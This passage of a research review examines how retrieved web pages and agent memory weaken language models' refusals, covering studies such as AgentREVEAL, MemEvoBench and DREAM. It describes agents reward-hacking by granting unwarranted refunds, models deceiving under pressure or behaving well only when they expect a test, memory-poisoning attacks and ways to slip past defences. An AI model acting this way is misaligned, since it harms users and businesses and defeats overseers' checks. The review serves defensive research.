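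About 82% of this model's unsafe answers therefore came after safe documents. Even with every harmful document removed from the store, the model would still give unsafe answers about 26 times as often as it did without retrieval. A document counted as harmful only if both judges flagged it, so some partly harmful documents may have been labelled safe, though the team checked a sample by hand and found the labels reliable.

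Some models put harmless information to harmful use. One used a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. Others added details from their training, despite being instructed to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more documents generally made the behaviour worse.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, while no other model refused more than 5%. A model that cannot find the answers to harmless questions will often fail to find the answers to harmful ones too.

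An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over well to RAG prompts. Developers mostly train models to refuse plain questions, whereas in RAG the models have to combine information from documents. Halloran saw a similar drop in refusals with ordinary RAG, but that drop probably came from retrieved examples of compliance, which Wikipedia does not provide.

### Refusal rates with Wikipedia and the web

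Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when models ran their own searches. They tested five models on two sets of questions about social bias and two sets of harmful requests, using one agent that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web, built with the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen. Refusal rates fell in all 60 combinations of model, question set and agent.

They also tried adding safety prompts that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before it searched, and to check its answer before giving it. The table shows refusal rates on one of the sets of harmful requests, with arrows from the rate without safety prompts to the rate with them.

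| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web, Agno | Web, AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% → 68% | 67% → 65% | 72% → 82% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% → 75% | 62% → 79% | 61% → 82% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% → 79% | 61% → 79% | 57% → 78% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% → 70% | 57% → 55% | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% → 70% | 57% → 73% | 63% → 68% |

Yu and colleagues list among their main findings that such prompts fail. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Llama recovered all its lost refusals with AutoGen and most of them with Agno, while Mistral recovered none with Agno. Averaged over all 60 combinations, the refusal rate was 86.6% without retrieval, 64.8% with it, and 74.8% with retrieval and safety prompts:

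share of the loss recovered = (74.8 − 64.8) / (86.6 − 64.8) ≈ 46%

Individual rates have margins of error of up to 12 points, so the average is more reliable than any one of them. An operator who adds a safety prompt can expect to undo perhaps half of the damage, but would need to test the prompt on a particular model before relying on it there.

The paper also claims that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have been deliberately modified to remove their refusals. The refusal rates support this for some models on the bias questions. But on both sets of harmful requests, every agent refused at least as often as the uncensored version of the same model.

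To look for the cause, Yu and colleagues varied how one model, Llama 3.2-3B, searched Wikipedia. Retrieving a single document noticeably reduced its refusals, and allowing four rounds of searching with ten documents each reduced them only slightly more. Using a better search method, which found 49.7% of the relevant documents in a separate test instead of 16.8%, did not make the agent less safe. They conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. But in every version the agent searched for material on the harmful request, so the experiment did not test the effect of unrelated pages.

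### One page, four ways of delivering it

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) chose the web pages themselves instead of letting the agent choose. Their test framework, AgentREVEAL, supplies a fixed web address and a saved copy of the page, so every model sees the same text. Their dataset, HarmURLBench, contains 1,405 real pages matched to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

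GPT-4 rated each page's relevance to the request and its stance toward it. Level 1 pages oppose the request, for example by warning against it. Level 2 pages discuss the subject without supplying what was requested, and level 5 pages supply it in full. All pages in the main tests were at least moderately relevant.

The same request and page then reached the model in different ways:

- **Control:** the model receives the harmful request alone.
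- **Inline:** the page's text is already in the prompt, followed by the request.
- **Agent:** one message gives the page's address and the harmful request, and the model calls a tool to fetch the page before it answers.
- **DEFER:** the user first asks the model only to fetch the page, then makes the harmful request in the next message.

The team tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, four of them versions of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages across the eight models were as follows.

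| Condition | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.80 |
| Inline | 2.47 |
| DEFER | 2.44 |
| Agent | 2.66 |
| Agent, stance level 1 (opposes the request) | 2.25 |
| Agent, level 2 | 2.73 |
| Agent, level 3 | 2.71 |
| Agent, level 4 | 2.71 |
| Agent, level 5 (supplies what it asks for) | 2.91 |
| Agent, off-topic page | 1.72 |

Even pages that opposed the request raised harmfulness from 1.80 to 2.25, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but after fetching a fire warden's guide to evacuating a building, it wrote a complete threat and added a note that such threats are illegal.

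The paper describes the rise as 25%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1, so the difference of 0.45 points is more informative. The average also includes 80 requests for copyrighted text, on which the models already scored 3.14 without retrieval and only 3.30 as agents. On the other 240 requests, fetching a page raised the score from about 1.35 to 2.45, a larger increase than in the overall average.

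The published averages may also overstate the effect. For all four Qwen models, the paper's 95% confidence interval for the paradox lies entirely below the difference between the averages. The paper also gives two rates of harmful responses without retrieval, 28.7% and 24.6%, so its analyses may have used different baselines. The midpoints of the intervals average 0.26 points rather than 0.45 for opposing pages, and 0.64 points rather than 0.86 for all relevant pages. The intervals for opposing pages exclude zero in five of the eight models.

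### What the equation adds up

Nawal and colleagues summarise their results for relevant pages in an equation:

increase in harmfulness = α + βB + γs

B is 1 if the model fetches the page for the harmful request and 0 if it does not. The stance s rises in equal steps from 0 at level 1 to 1 at level 5. The averages in the table give the three coefficients:

β = Agent − DEFER = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22

γ = level 5 − level 1 = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66

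α = (level 1 − Control) − β = 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23

A relevant page adds 0.23 points even if it opposes the request, fetching it for that request adds 0.22, and going from an opposing page to a fully enabling one adds 0.66. The paper defines α by DEFER's score on opposing pages but does not tabulate that score, so the value of α used here assumes that fetching adds the same amount at every stance.

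The equation fits levels 1 and 5 exactly, because those scores determine its coefficients. At level 2, where s is 0.25, it predicts

1.80 + 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.25 ≈ 2.42

The actual score was 2.73. Most of the effect of stance, 0.48 of the 0.66 points, appears between levels 1 and 2, and the next two levels add nothing. A page can therefore produce most of the effect without containing harmful instructions, as long as it discusses the subject without opposing the request. This comparison is less tightly controlled than the one between Agent and DEFER, because pages with different stances may also differ in length or authority.

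### Fetching first makes refusal less likely

Agent scored higher than DEFER in seven of the eight models, although both used the same tool and the same page. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to "commitment bias", arguing that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun to carry it out by fetching a page. The instructions in both conditions also told the model to call the tool before giving any explanation, so in the Agent condition it had little opportunity to refuse before calling it.

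DEFER differs from Agent in other ways too, and the team tested several of them. An extra message might give the model another chance to refuse, so they put a greeting before the usual Agent prompt, using six models and the pages at stance level 5. The greeting lowered harmfulness by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for DEFER. The page might instead lose influence as the conversation continues, but adding one trivia question between the fetch and the harmful request lowered the score by only 0.11 points, and a second lowered it by a further 0.02.

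Tool-output labels alone do not explain the gap. When the team put the page in the user's message with these labels around it, harmfulness was lower than in the Agent condition for eight of nine models, by 0.17 points on average across all nine. This does not rule out that models trust text more when it looks like the output of a tool, because the page was in a user's message in this test and in a tool's message in the Agent condition. A tighter test would insert a tool call written by the harness into the conversation, so that the only difference was whether the model had made the call itself.

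Among the Qwen models, the gap between Agent and DEFER shrank from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion. Larger models may be better at recovering from a bad start. Even in the smaller models, fetching the page was only part of the problem, since just pasting it into the prompt raised the average from 1.80 to 2.47.

### Topic words and stored knowledge

Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a harmful subject makes the model draw on what it learned about that subject in training, whatever position the page takes. For two Qwen models, they took pages that opposed the harmful subject and scored them on the same scale as the answers that followed. The pages scored about 2 and the answers more than 4, so most of the harmful detail cannot have come from the pages. They also had each model answer the same requests with its refusals disabled and no page. In 21 of 25 cases,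 the agent's wording was closer to this uncensored answer than to the page.

They then changed the page and measured the probability that the response would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry".

| Text retrieved | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Same page with harmful terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

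Replacing the harmful terms restored most of the refusals, even though the page kept its warnings and sentence structure. The first word is a crude measure of refusal, because a model asked to answer from a page may begin "Based on the page" whether or not it then refuses. This could exaggerate the drop from the first row to the second. It should matter less when comparing the three pages, since the prompt asked the model to use the page each time.

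It is less clear how the requests were chosen. The paper reports using 50 requests per model, drawn from a pool of 100, for which an opposing page had increased harmfulness. Elsewhere it reports only 26 and 28 such requests in the same pools.

The team also paired harmful requests with off-topic pages about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a flaw in the Linux operating system. Some of these pages gave explicit instructions, but average harmfulness was 1.72, slightly below the score without retrieval. Harmful text in the prompt weakened refusals only when it concerned the subject of the request.

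### Does it matter what the agent retrieves?

Yu and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues seem to disagree, but they varied different things. Yu and colleagues changed the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text while the agent kept searching for the same subject. Testing whether relevance matters requires holding the request fixed and replacing a relevant page with an irrelevant one, as AgentREVEAL does. Its results are compatible with what Yu and colleagues observed, since further pages may add little if one relevant page is enough to weaken a refusal. Yu and colleagues' experiment does not establish the broader claim that the effect is independent of the content.

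In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran an independent test with a similar design. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and chose the documents themselves, so search quality would not affect the results. Five open models answered 346 of these questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

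Documents containing the answer produced the most unsafe responses in every model, and random documents the fewest. Documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer clearly raised the rate of unsafe responses only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate rose slightly from a low level in Phi-4, and stayed near or below the rate without retrieval in Gemma, Llama and Ministral.

The two studies agree on the models they share, although this result looks like a partial failure to reproduce the Safe Source Paradox. In AgentREVEAL, opposing pages raised harmfulness by 0.93 points in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.17 in Llama-3.1-8B and not at all in Gemma-3-12B. The published differences average 0.70 points for the four Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four. The effect of harmless but relevant pages may therefore depend heavily on the model, and the choice of models strongly affects AgentREVEAL's average.

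Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that unrelated documents can make a model look safer than it is. When Phi-4 was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents without being given any documents, it replied that it could not help with harmful activities. When it was given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not contain the information. Both responses are harmless, but only the first shows that the model was unwilling to help.

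The same thing could explain AgentREVEAL's low score for off-topic pages, because its prompt told the model to answer from the page. Another of its tests helps to rule this out. Six models fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles, then received the harmful request with no mention of the article. Their mean harmfulness was 1.74, close to their average of 1.80 without retrieval. They had no reason to look for the answer in the article, and it neither weakened nor strengthened their refusals. Relevance therefore seems to matter, at least for these small open models.

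### Commercial and newer models

Nawal and colleagues repeated both comparisons with commercial models, using pages that opposed the request. The table gives the changes in mean harmfulness.

| Model | Opposing page compared with no retrieval | Agent compared with DEFER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
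| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly every request with or without an opposing page, so the paradox barely appeared in them. The first column also leaves out copyright requests, on which an opposing page lowered harmfulness by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the models. Nawal and colleagues exclude these requests because the pages discussed copyright enforcement instead of the requested work. This is reasonable, but the averages for the open models include copyright requests, and including them here would probably have made the overall change negative for those four.

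DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite of the second effect. It gave harmful responses to 23.1% of requests when it fetched the page for the request and 32.7% under DEFER. The paper doesn't explain why. An operator who adopted DEFER for that model based on the other results would have made it less safe.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced them with much more capable ones. Newer models are hard to test, partly because the questions may break the providers' rules. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models for this reason and ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark.

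Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran the closest test on 2026 models in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*. They put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. A request counted as successful if any of the model's three attempts at it was harmful. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for direct requests, which used no trick to get round the model's training.

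| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

The increases were large for GPT-5.2 and had disappeared by GPT-6-Luna. That is encouraging for plain requests, but one request out of 50 is worth two percentage points, so the test could not detect a small effect. The test also provides little evidence about retrieval in particular, because a scientific harness changes the instructions, the tools and the number of steps as well as the available information, and Lee and colleagues did not separate these. Results differed widely between harnesses running the same model, which suggests that the details of the software matter a great deal.

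### What reduced the harm

AgentREVEAL also tested several changes to the pipeline. Summarising replaced each page with a 400-word digest, and chunking gave the model only the five passages most relevant to the request. The output filter used Llama Guard 3 to replace flagged responses with refusals. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful (a score of at least 3).

| Change | Models | No retrieval | Agent | Agent with the change |
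|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch before the request (DEFER) | 8 | 24.6% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Summarise the page | 6 | 22.2% | 46.9% | 38.9% |
| Select relevant chunks | 6 | 22.2% | 46.9% | 45.4% |
| Filter the output | 8 | 24.6% | 46.4% | 5.1% |

DEFER removed 38% of the increase that retrieval caused, and summaries removed 32%. Chunking removed only 6%, and it made two of the six models worse. The weak effect of chunking is consistent with relevance causing the problem, because the search keeps the passages closest to the harmful request. A summary also preserves the topic, though it drops much of the detail.

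DEFER improved accuracy as well as safety. On 94 trivia questions, seven models averaged 85% accuracy when they fetched the page first and 68.5% when they fetched and answered in one turn. But DEFER works only if the harness knows which page to fetch before the model sees the request. An agent that has to search for its own pages needs to see the request first to decide what to look for.

Filtering the output was by far the most effective change. Nawal and colleagues emphasise that, with filtering, agents still produced 42% more harmful responses than models without retrieval. But the rates were only 5.1% for agents and 3.6% for models without retrieval, both far below the rate for models with neither retrieval nor a filter. False alarms are a bigger problem, as the filter's false positive rate was 21 to 25% for agents, compared with 7 to 9% without retrieval.

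Checking the pages before the model reads them helped much less. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39% of the pages that fully supplied the requested content and 19% of those that opposed the request. Most of the pages are not harmful in themselves, so a filter that checks only the page has little to detect.

A filter that reads the request can do better. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97% of HarmBench's harmful requests when it saw only the request. It flagged 86% when it saw the request and the page together, apparently because harmless text made the pair look safer. When a neutral request to summarise the page replaced the harmful one, it flagged only 35% of the pairs. An operator should therefore check the request before retrieving anything. This check may miss disguised requests, however, because HarmBench's requests state their purpose openly, and Llama Guard 3 missed most of the disguised attacks in tests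 of another guard, SafeHarbor.

The model itself could also decline to fetch the page. In a follow-up, *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a harmful request with a page's address and let them decide whether to fetch it. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the requests. About a third of these calls came with a written refusal, so a developer who reads only the text could wrongly believe that the model had stopped. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

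Safety warnings in the system prompt or the tool's description reduced the share of harmful requests for which models fetched a page by an average of 14 percentage points. With both warnings, that share still ranged from 6% to 72% across models. Models could also give harmful answers without fetching a page. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but 65% of its answers without a page were harmful.

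The remaining option is to train models to refuse while they search, as An and colleagues recommend. *COMPASS* (2026) reports one attempt with Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three benchmarks, the harmful response rate was 46.4% for the original model, 60.0% with ordinary RAG and 61.4% as a search agent. Safety training designed for search lowered the agent's rate to 27.8%, and an earlier method of the same kind lowered it to 31.7%. Both trained agents were therefore safer with search than the original model was without it. An agent trained with Search-R1, which lacks this safety component, had a rate of 67.4%, so training a model to search does not by itself restore its refusals.

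## Keeping an agent's memory from teaching unsafe behaviour

A web page influences an agent only while its text is in the prompt. If the agent saves a record of what it did, searches of its memory can return that record for months. The memory can teach unsafe behaviour if the agent saves unsafe lessons from its apparent successes, or if an attacker plants an entry.

### How a refund becomes a habit

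Suppose a shop's customer-service agent saves every conversation that a customer rates five stars, along with the action it took. Customers often write in about a blinking light on their coffee machine, which only means the machine needs descaling. Of 40 such customers, the agent gives 8 a refund and explains descaling to the other 32. All 8 refunds earn five stars, but only 8 of the explanations do.

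refunds as a share of conversations = 8 / 40 = 20%

refunds as a share of the store = 8 / (8 + 8) = 50%

When the next customer asks about the light, about half of the closest cases show a refund, so the agent may offer one that nobody asked for. If it copies the proportions in the store, it will refund 20 of the next 40 customers and explain descaling to the other 20, of whom 5 will give five stars. The store will then hold 28 refunds and 13 explanations, raising the share of refunds to 68%.

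Every record in this memory store is accurate, and nobody has attacked it. But the ratings measure how pleased customers were, not whether the shop owed them refunds. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "deployment-time reward hacking" when an agent repeats whatever earned high ratings, even if doing so harms the user or the business. This is one form of misevolution, their term for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself by updating its memory, tools, workflow or weights.

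In one simulation, a customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds and received ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten test requests are too few to time the jump precisely, but a single well-rated mistake seems to have been enough to change the agent's behaviour.

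### Unsafe rates with and without memory

For their main test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand. Each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance gave the agent a list of past actions with the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user said they had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Averaged over seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the memories, and none were unsafe without them. GPT-5 had the lowest unsafe rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Because the memories were handwritten, the test shows that biased memories can cause unsafe responses, but not how often an agent would form such memories itself.

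In another experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B built its memory from real work, spending three rounds fixing software problems and summarising the strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of requests without them and 54.4% with them, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With memory, the agent therefore neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases. The comparison did not control for the longer prompt, which may explain part of the drop in refusals.

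Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a 40-case test with the same design on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. The table gives the unsafe rate in each area, averaged over the models.

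| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In sales, 10 of the 11 models were already unsafe in 40 to 80% of cases without memory, so memory explains only part of the unsafe behaviour there. In the other areas, it explains nearly all of it. The reminder worked unevenly, lowering GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100% to 0% but leaving its rate in customer service at 100%.

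Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the memory tests, so a biased store does not mislead every model. It did less well when the store held tools. In the tool tests, an agent wrote and saved a small program for one task, then searched for it when given a similar but more sensitive task. The 11 models produced unsafe results in 24 to 56% of 25 such cases, and Claude's rate was 40%. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

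A memory that changes during use does not always get worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where they could edit their own instruction files. The team then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them with instructions hidden in web pages. In all four models, the attacks succeeded less often than with the original file, by 3 to 20 percentage points, though the 3-point drop is a single case out of 30 tests. The team suspects that the many posts about security on Moltbook made the agents more careful, in which case a different forum could have had the opposite effect.

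### Biased ratings and a tool for corrections

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested the effect of ratings more directly. Their benchmark has 108 question-answering cases, on subjects such as health and money, and 83 cases in which the agent uses tools. Each case starts with a store of correct and misleading entries. Most of the misleading entries are nearly true. For example, several may report that coffee relieved a headache without mentioning a limit, and the agent then recommends repeated cups. The agent answers three related requests in turn, and each response is added to the store before the next request. In half the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers.

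The table shows how often the memories misled the agent in the third round, averaged over nine models.

| Set-up | Questions | Questions, biased ratings | Tool tasks | Tool tasks, biased ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 75% | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| Safety prompt | 55% | 70% | 83% | 87% |
| Safety prompt and correction tool | 35% | 50% | 76% | 82% |

In the first round, before the ratings could have any effect, the average for questions was 76% with or without them. By the third round, biased ratings had added ten points. Comparing rounds is less reliable, because the later requests may be harder. Even without any memory, Qwen3-32B failed 78% of the first-round tool tasks and 89% of the third-round ones.

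Xie and colleagues also removed the memory to see how much of the harm it caused. For three models answering questions, the average failure rate over all rounds was 49% without memory and 76% with it. For the two models tested on tool tasks, the rate was 83% with or without memory. In those tasks, the tools themselves return private or misleading data, which may be enough to cause the failures. The paper's claim that memory contributes significantly to unsafe behaviour therefore holds for the questions but not for the tool tasks.

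The correction tool lets the agent rewrite a misleading entry before it answers. On questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed less often with this tool (13 to 19%) than with no memory (21 to 32%). However, the agents could also search the web on these questions, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues switched to A-MEM, a more structured memory system, the correction tool made tool tasks less safe in five of the six comparisons that did not use biased ratings. Models generally became worse at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds.

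### Planted entries

An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of harm that biased ratings cause by accident. AgentPoison, a 2024 study, showed that a few entries planted in an agent's memory can make it take an action the attacker chose, without any change to the model's weights. Later work showed that the attacker may not need direct access to the memory, because an agent that saves its conversations can record harmful material from ordinary-looking requests. If nothing marks the resulting action as a failure, the agent may save it as a success, which strengthens the attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that restarting an agent used to clear a successful attack, but a planted memory survives the restart.

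A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, looks for memory entries that lead the agent to an unusual conclusion. Suppose the payment agent retrieves five past cases for the request to collect 30 dollars from Daniel. A-MemGuard has the agent reason from each case separately and compares the results. If four cases lead to the request tool and one leads to a transfer to an unknown account, it discards the fifth. It also saves a description of the failure in a second store, which the agent consults before future actions.

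This comparison depends on most of the retrieved entries being sound. In the coffee-machine store, where 68% of the cases show a refund, a search that returns five cases would usually include three or four with refunds. The comparison would then flag the correct explanation as the anomaly. Some of MemEvoBench's stores are built this way, with several sources repeating the same flawed advice.

### Repairing a memory by forgetting

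Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a repair method called DREAM. Instead of checking entries each time the agent retrieves them, it periodically goes through the whole store and gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1. The search then ranks entries by

score = w × cos(request, entry)

An entry with a weight near zero stays in the store but almost never reaches the prompt. To find suspicious entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding and combines three numbers:

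- the similarity s between the noisy embedding and the original
- a measure that compares s with the noisy embedding's similarity to the average of the whole store
- e²⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾, which Liu, Liang and colleagues describe as a measure of coherence

An entry becomes suspicious if its total is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Its weight then shrinks with each pass:

new weight = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − c)

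Here c measures, from 0 to 1, how much the entry has contributed to successful tasks. In the tests on medical records, λ₀ was 0.4 and k was 10. An entry with a suspicion of 0.5 and no successes (c = 0) then has λ = 2.4, so one pass reduces its weight to 9%. With the same suspicion and c = 0.9, λ is 0.24 and the entry keeps 79% of its weight.

The team tested DREAM against AgentPoison and against MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary requests. The agents answered general-knowledge questions and questions about two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4-mini. The attack success rate is before the slash, and the accuracy on normal requests is after it.

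| Attack and task | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% / 71% | 65% / 74% | 2% / 85% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% / 55% | 12% / 54% | 0% / 62% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60% / 26% | 7% / 47% | 0% / 61% |
| MINJA, eICU | 91% / 70% | 14% / 58% | 2% / 77% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63% / 44% | 0% / 42% | 0% / 49% |
| MINJA, general questions | 91% / 29% | 69% / 20% | 12% / 58% |

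DREAM also took less time and used fewer tokens than A-MemGuard, which has to reason from each memory separately. Answering ten requests took DREAM 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens, compared with roughly 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens for A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard's designers did not run these tests and might have got better results from it.

Other defences did better than DREAM in some comparisons. A language model that screened the retrieved entries stopped every MINJA attack on general questions, while DREAM let 12% through. With a different search model, DREAM's accuracy on general questions under AgentPoison was 36.5%, while a simple text classifier reached 50.5% and blocked slightly more attacks.

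It is also unclear why DREAM works. The third number in its probe depends only on s, so it ranks entries in the same order as s. Yet Liu, Liang and colleagues report that s barely separates planted entries from genuine ones and that the third number does much better. Their component tests on eICU are also puzzling. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time with only the first number and 2% with only the second, but 77% with those two together. The best settings also differed between agents, and the headline accuracies match the best results from the tests used to compare settings. An operator with a new agent could not count on finding settings that work as well.

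An attacker who knew how the probe works might design entries to pass it. Liu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the attacker would need more knowledge than current attacks require.

DREAM could even reinforce unsafe lessons that the agent taught itself. The refund records in the coffee-machine store are genuine cases with an excellent success rate. If the probe found nothing unusual and c was above 0.5, each pass would move their weights closer to 1. This follows from the published formula, but nobody has measured it, because the team tested only planted entries.

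### Choices in running a memory

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, separates permission to store something from authority to influence the agent's decisions. An operator could let an agent save notes freely but allow only reviewed entries into its prompt as examples. Automatic review alone may be weak. When Lin, Deng and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent, its security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the route the agent uses to update itself. The evidence for letting the agent correct its own entries is mixed, as the MemEvoBench results show.

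Each entry should also record where it came from, including which older entries were in the prompt when the agent acted. Otherwise, an operator who discovers the first improper refund cannot tell which later refunds copied it. MemEvoBench labels its question-answering entries by source, such as personal notes or forum posts, but Xie and colleagues did not vary the labels, so their tests do not show whether a model uses them well.

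The memory store in the coffee-machine example went wrong because it kept entries based on a single rating. A separate safety score, for whether the action was permitted, would have kept the improper refunds out or let the store label them as examples of what to avoid. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue more generally that evidence of an entry's usefulness is not permission to reuse it more widely. The jump after one well-rated refund and the ten points that biased ratings added in MemEvoBench both support separate scores, but neither experiment tested them. The safety score would also need a reliable judge, because one that the agent's customers could influence would bring the problem back.

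Expiry dates limit how long a bad entry can do harm. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the rate of memory-induced violations stayed flat for an agent that kept only recent items. But expiry does little against a habit the agent keeps repeating, because by the time the oldest refund record expires, the agent will have written many new ones. Expiry also deletes useful warnings about rare events.

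Restoring an earlier copy of the store, known as rollback, can break such a habit. Lin, Deng and colleagues note that an operator can restore text exactly, whereas changes to a model's weights cannot be precisely reversed. The operator also needs to know which copy to restore, and could find out by running the same test requests at regular intervals and saving a copy of the store each time. In Shao and colleagues' simulated agent, the unsafe rate jumped at round 60, so the operator would have restored the copy from round 50, losing any good lessons from the ten rounds in between.

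Restoring the memory store, like deleting a record, misses any copies the agent saved elsewhere. The OpenClaw agents on Moltbook kept what they learned in six forms, including log files, program code and their own instruction files. Chen, Feng and colleagues observe that one success proves that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every place from which the bad entry could affect the agent again. They found little evidence on repairing material derived from a bad entry, or on whether the agent stays safe once it resumes learning.

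Safety rules need protection from these clean-up methods. A rule about emergencies may go unused for a year, so a program that removes old or rarely used entries would delete it. Under DREAM's published rules, an entry with no record of success appears to lose about a third of its weight on each pass (e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67), even when its suspicion is zero. The simplest protection is to keep safety rules in a separate store that the agent can read but not change. On Moltbook, agents whose instruction files put security first mostly left those files alone, but this depended on the models' tendencies, whereas a file permission would guarantee it. People still need to be able to revise the rules, since a guard's memory can also lead it to refuse harmless requests.

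### Could memory help an agent deceive?

The agents in these experiments were not trying to hide anything, but some researchers worry that episodic memory, a record of events the agent took part in, could also help an agent with a bad goal deceive people. To keep up a deception for weeks, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told each person, so that its later reports stay consistent. It might also find a pattern in its records of safety tests, such as a check every Monday, and behave well only when it expects a test.

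There is little direct evidence that agents use memory to keep a false story consistent. In one experiment, researchers put OpenAI's GPT-4 under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation. It deceived people roughly three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. But a scratchpad holds thoughts about the current task, not a record of past events, so the result may reflect the extra reasoning. The planted goal that led a later agent to delete a team's folder is a closer example, but it does not show this use of memory either.

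The same records could help people catch a deceptive agent by letting them compare what it did with what it reported. This works only if people can read the records and the agent cannot alter them. MemEvoBench's correction tool conflicts with that requirement because it replaces the original entry. A safer version would save the correction alongside the original, so the agent retrieves the corrected text while investigators can read both.
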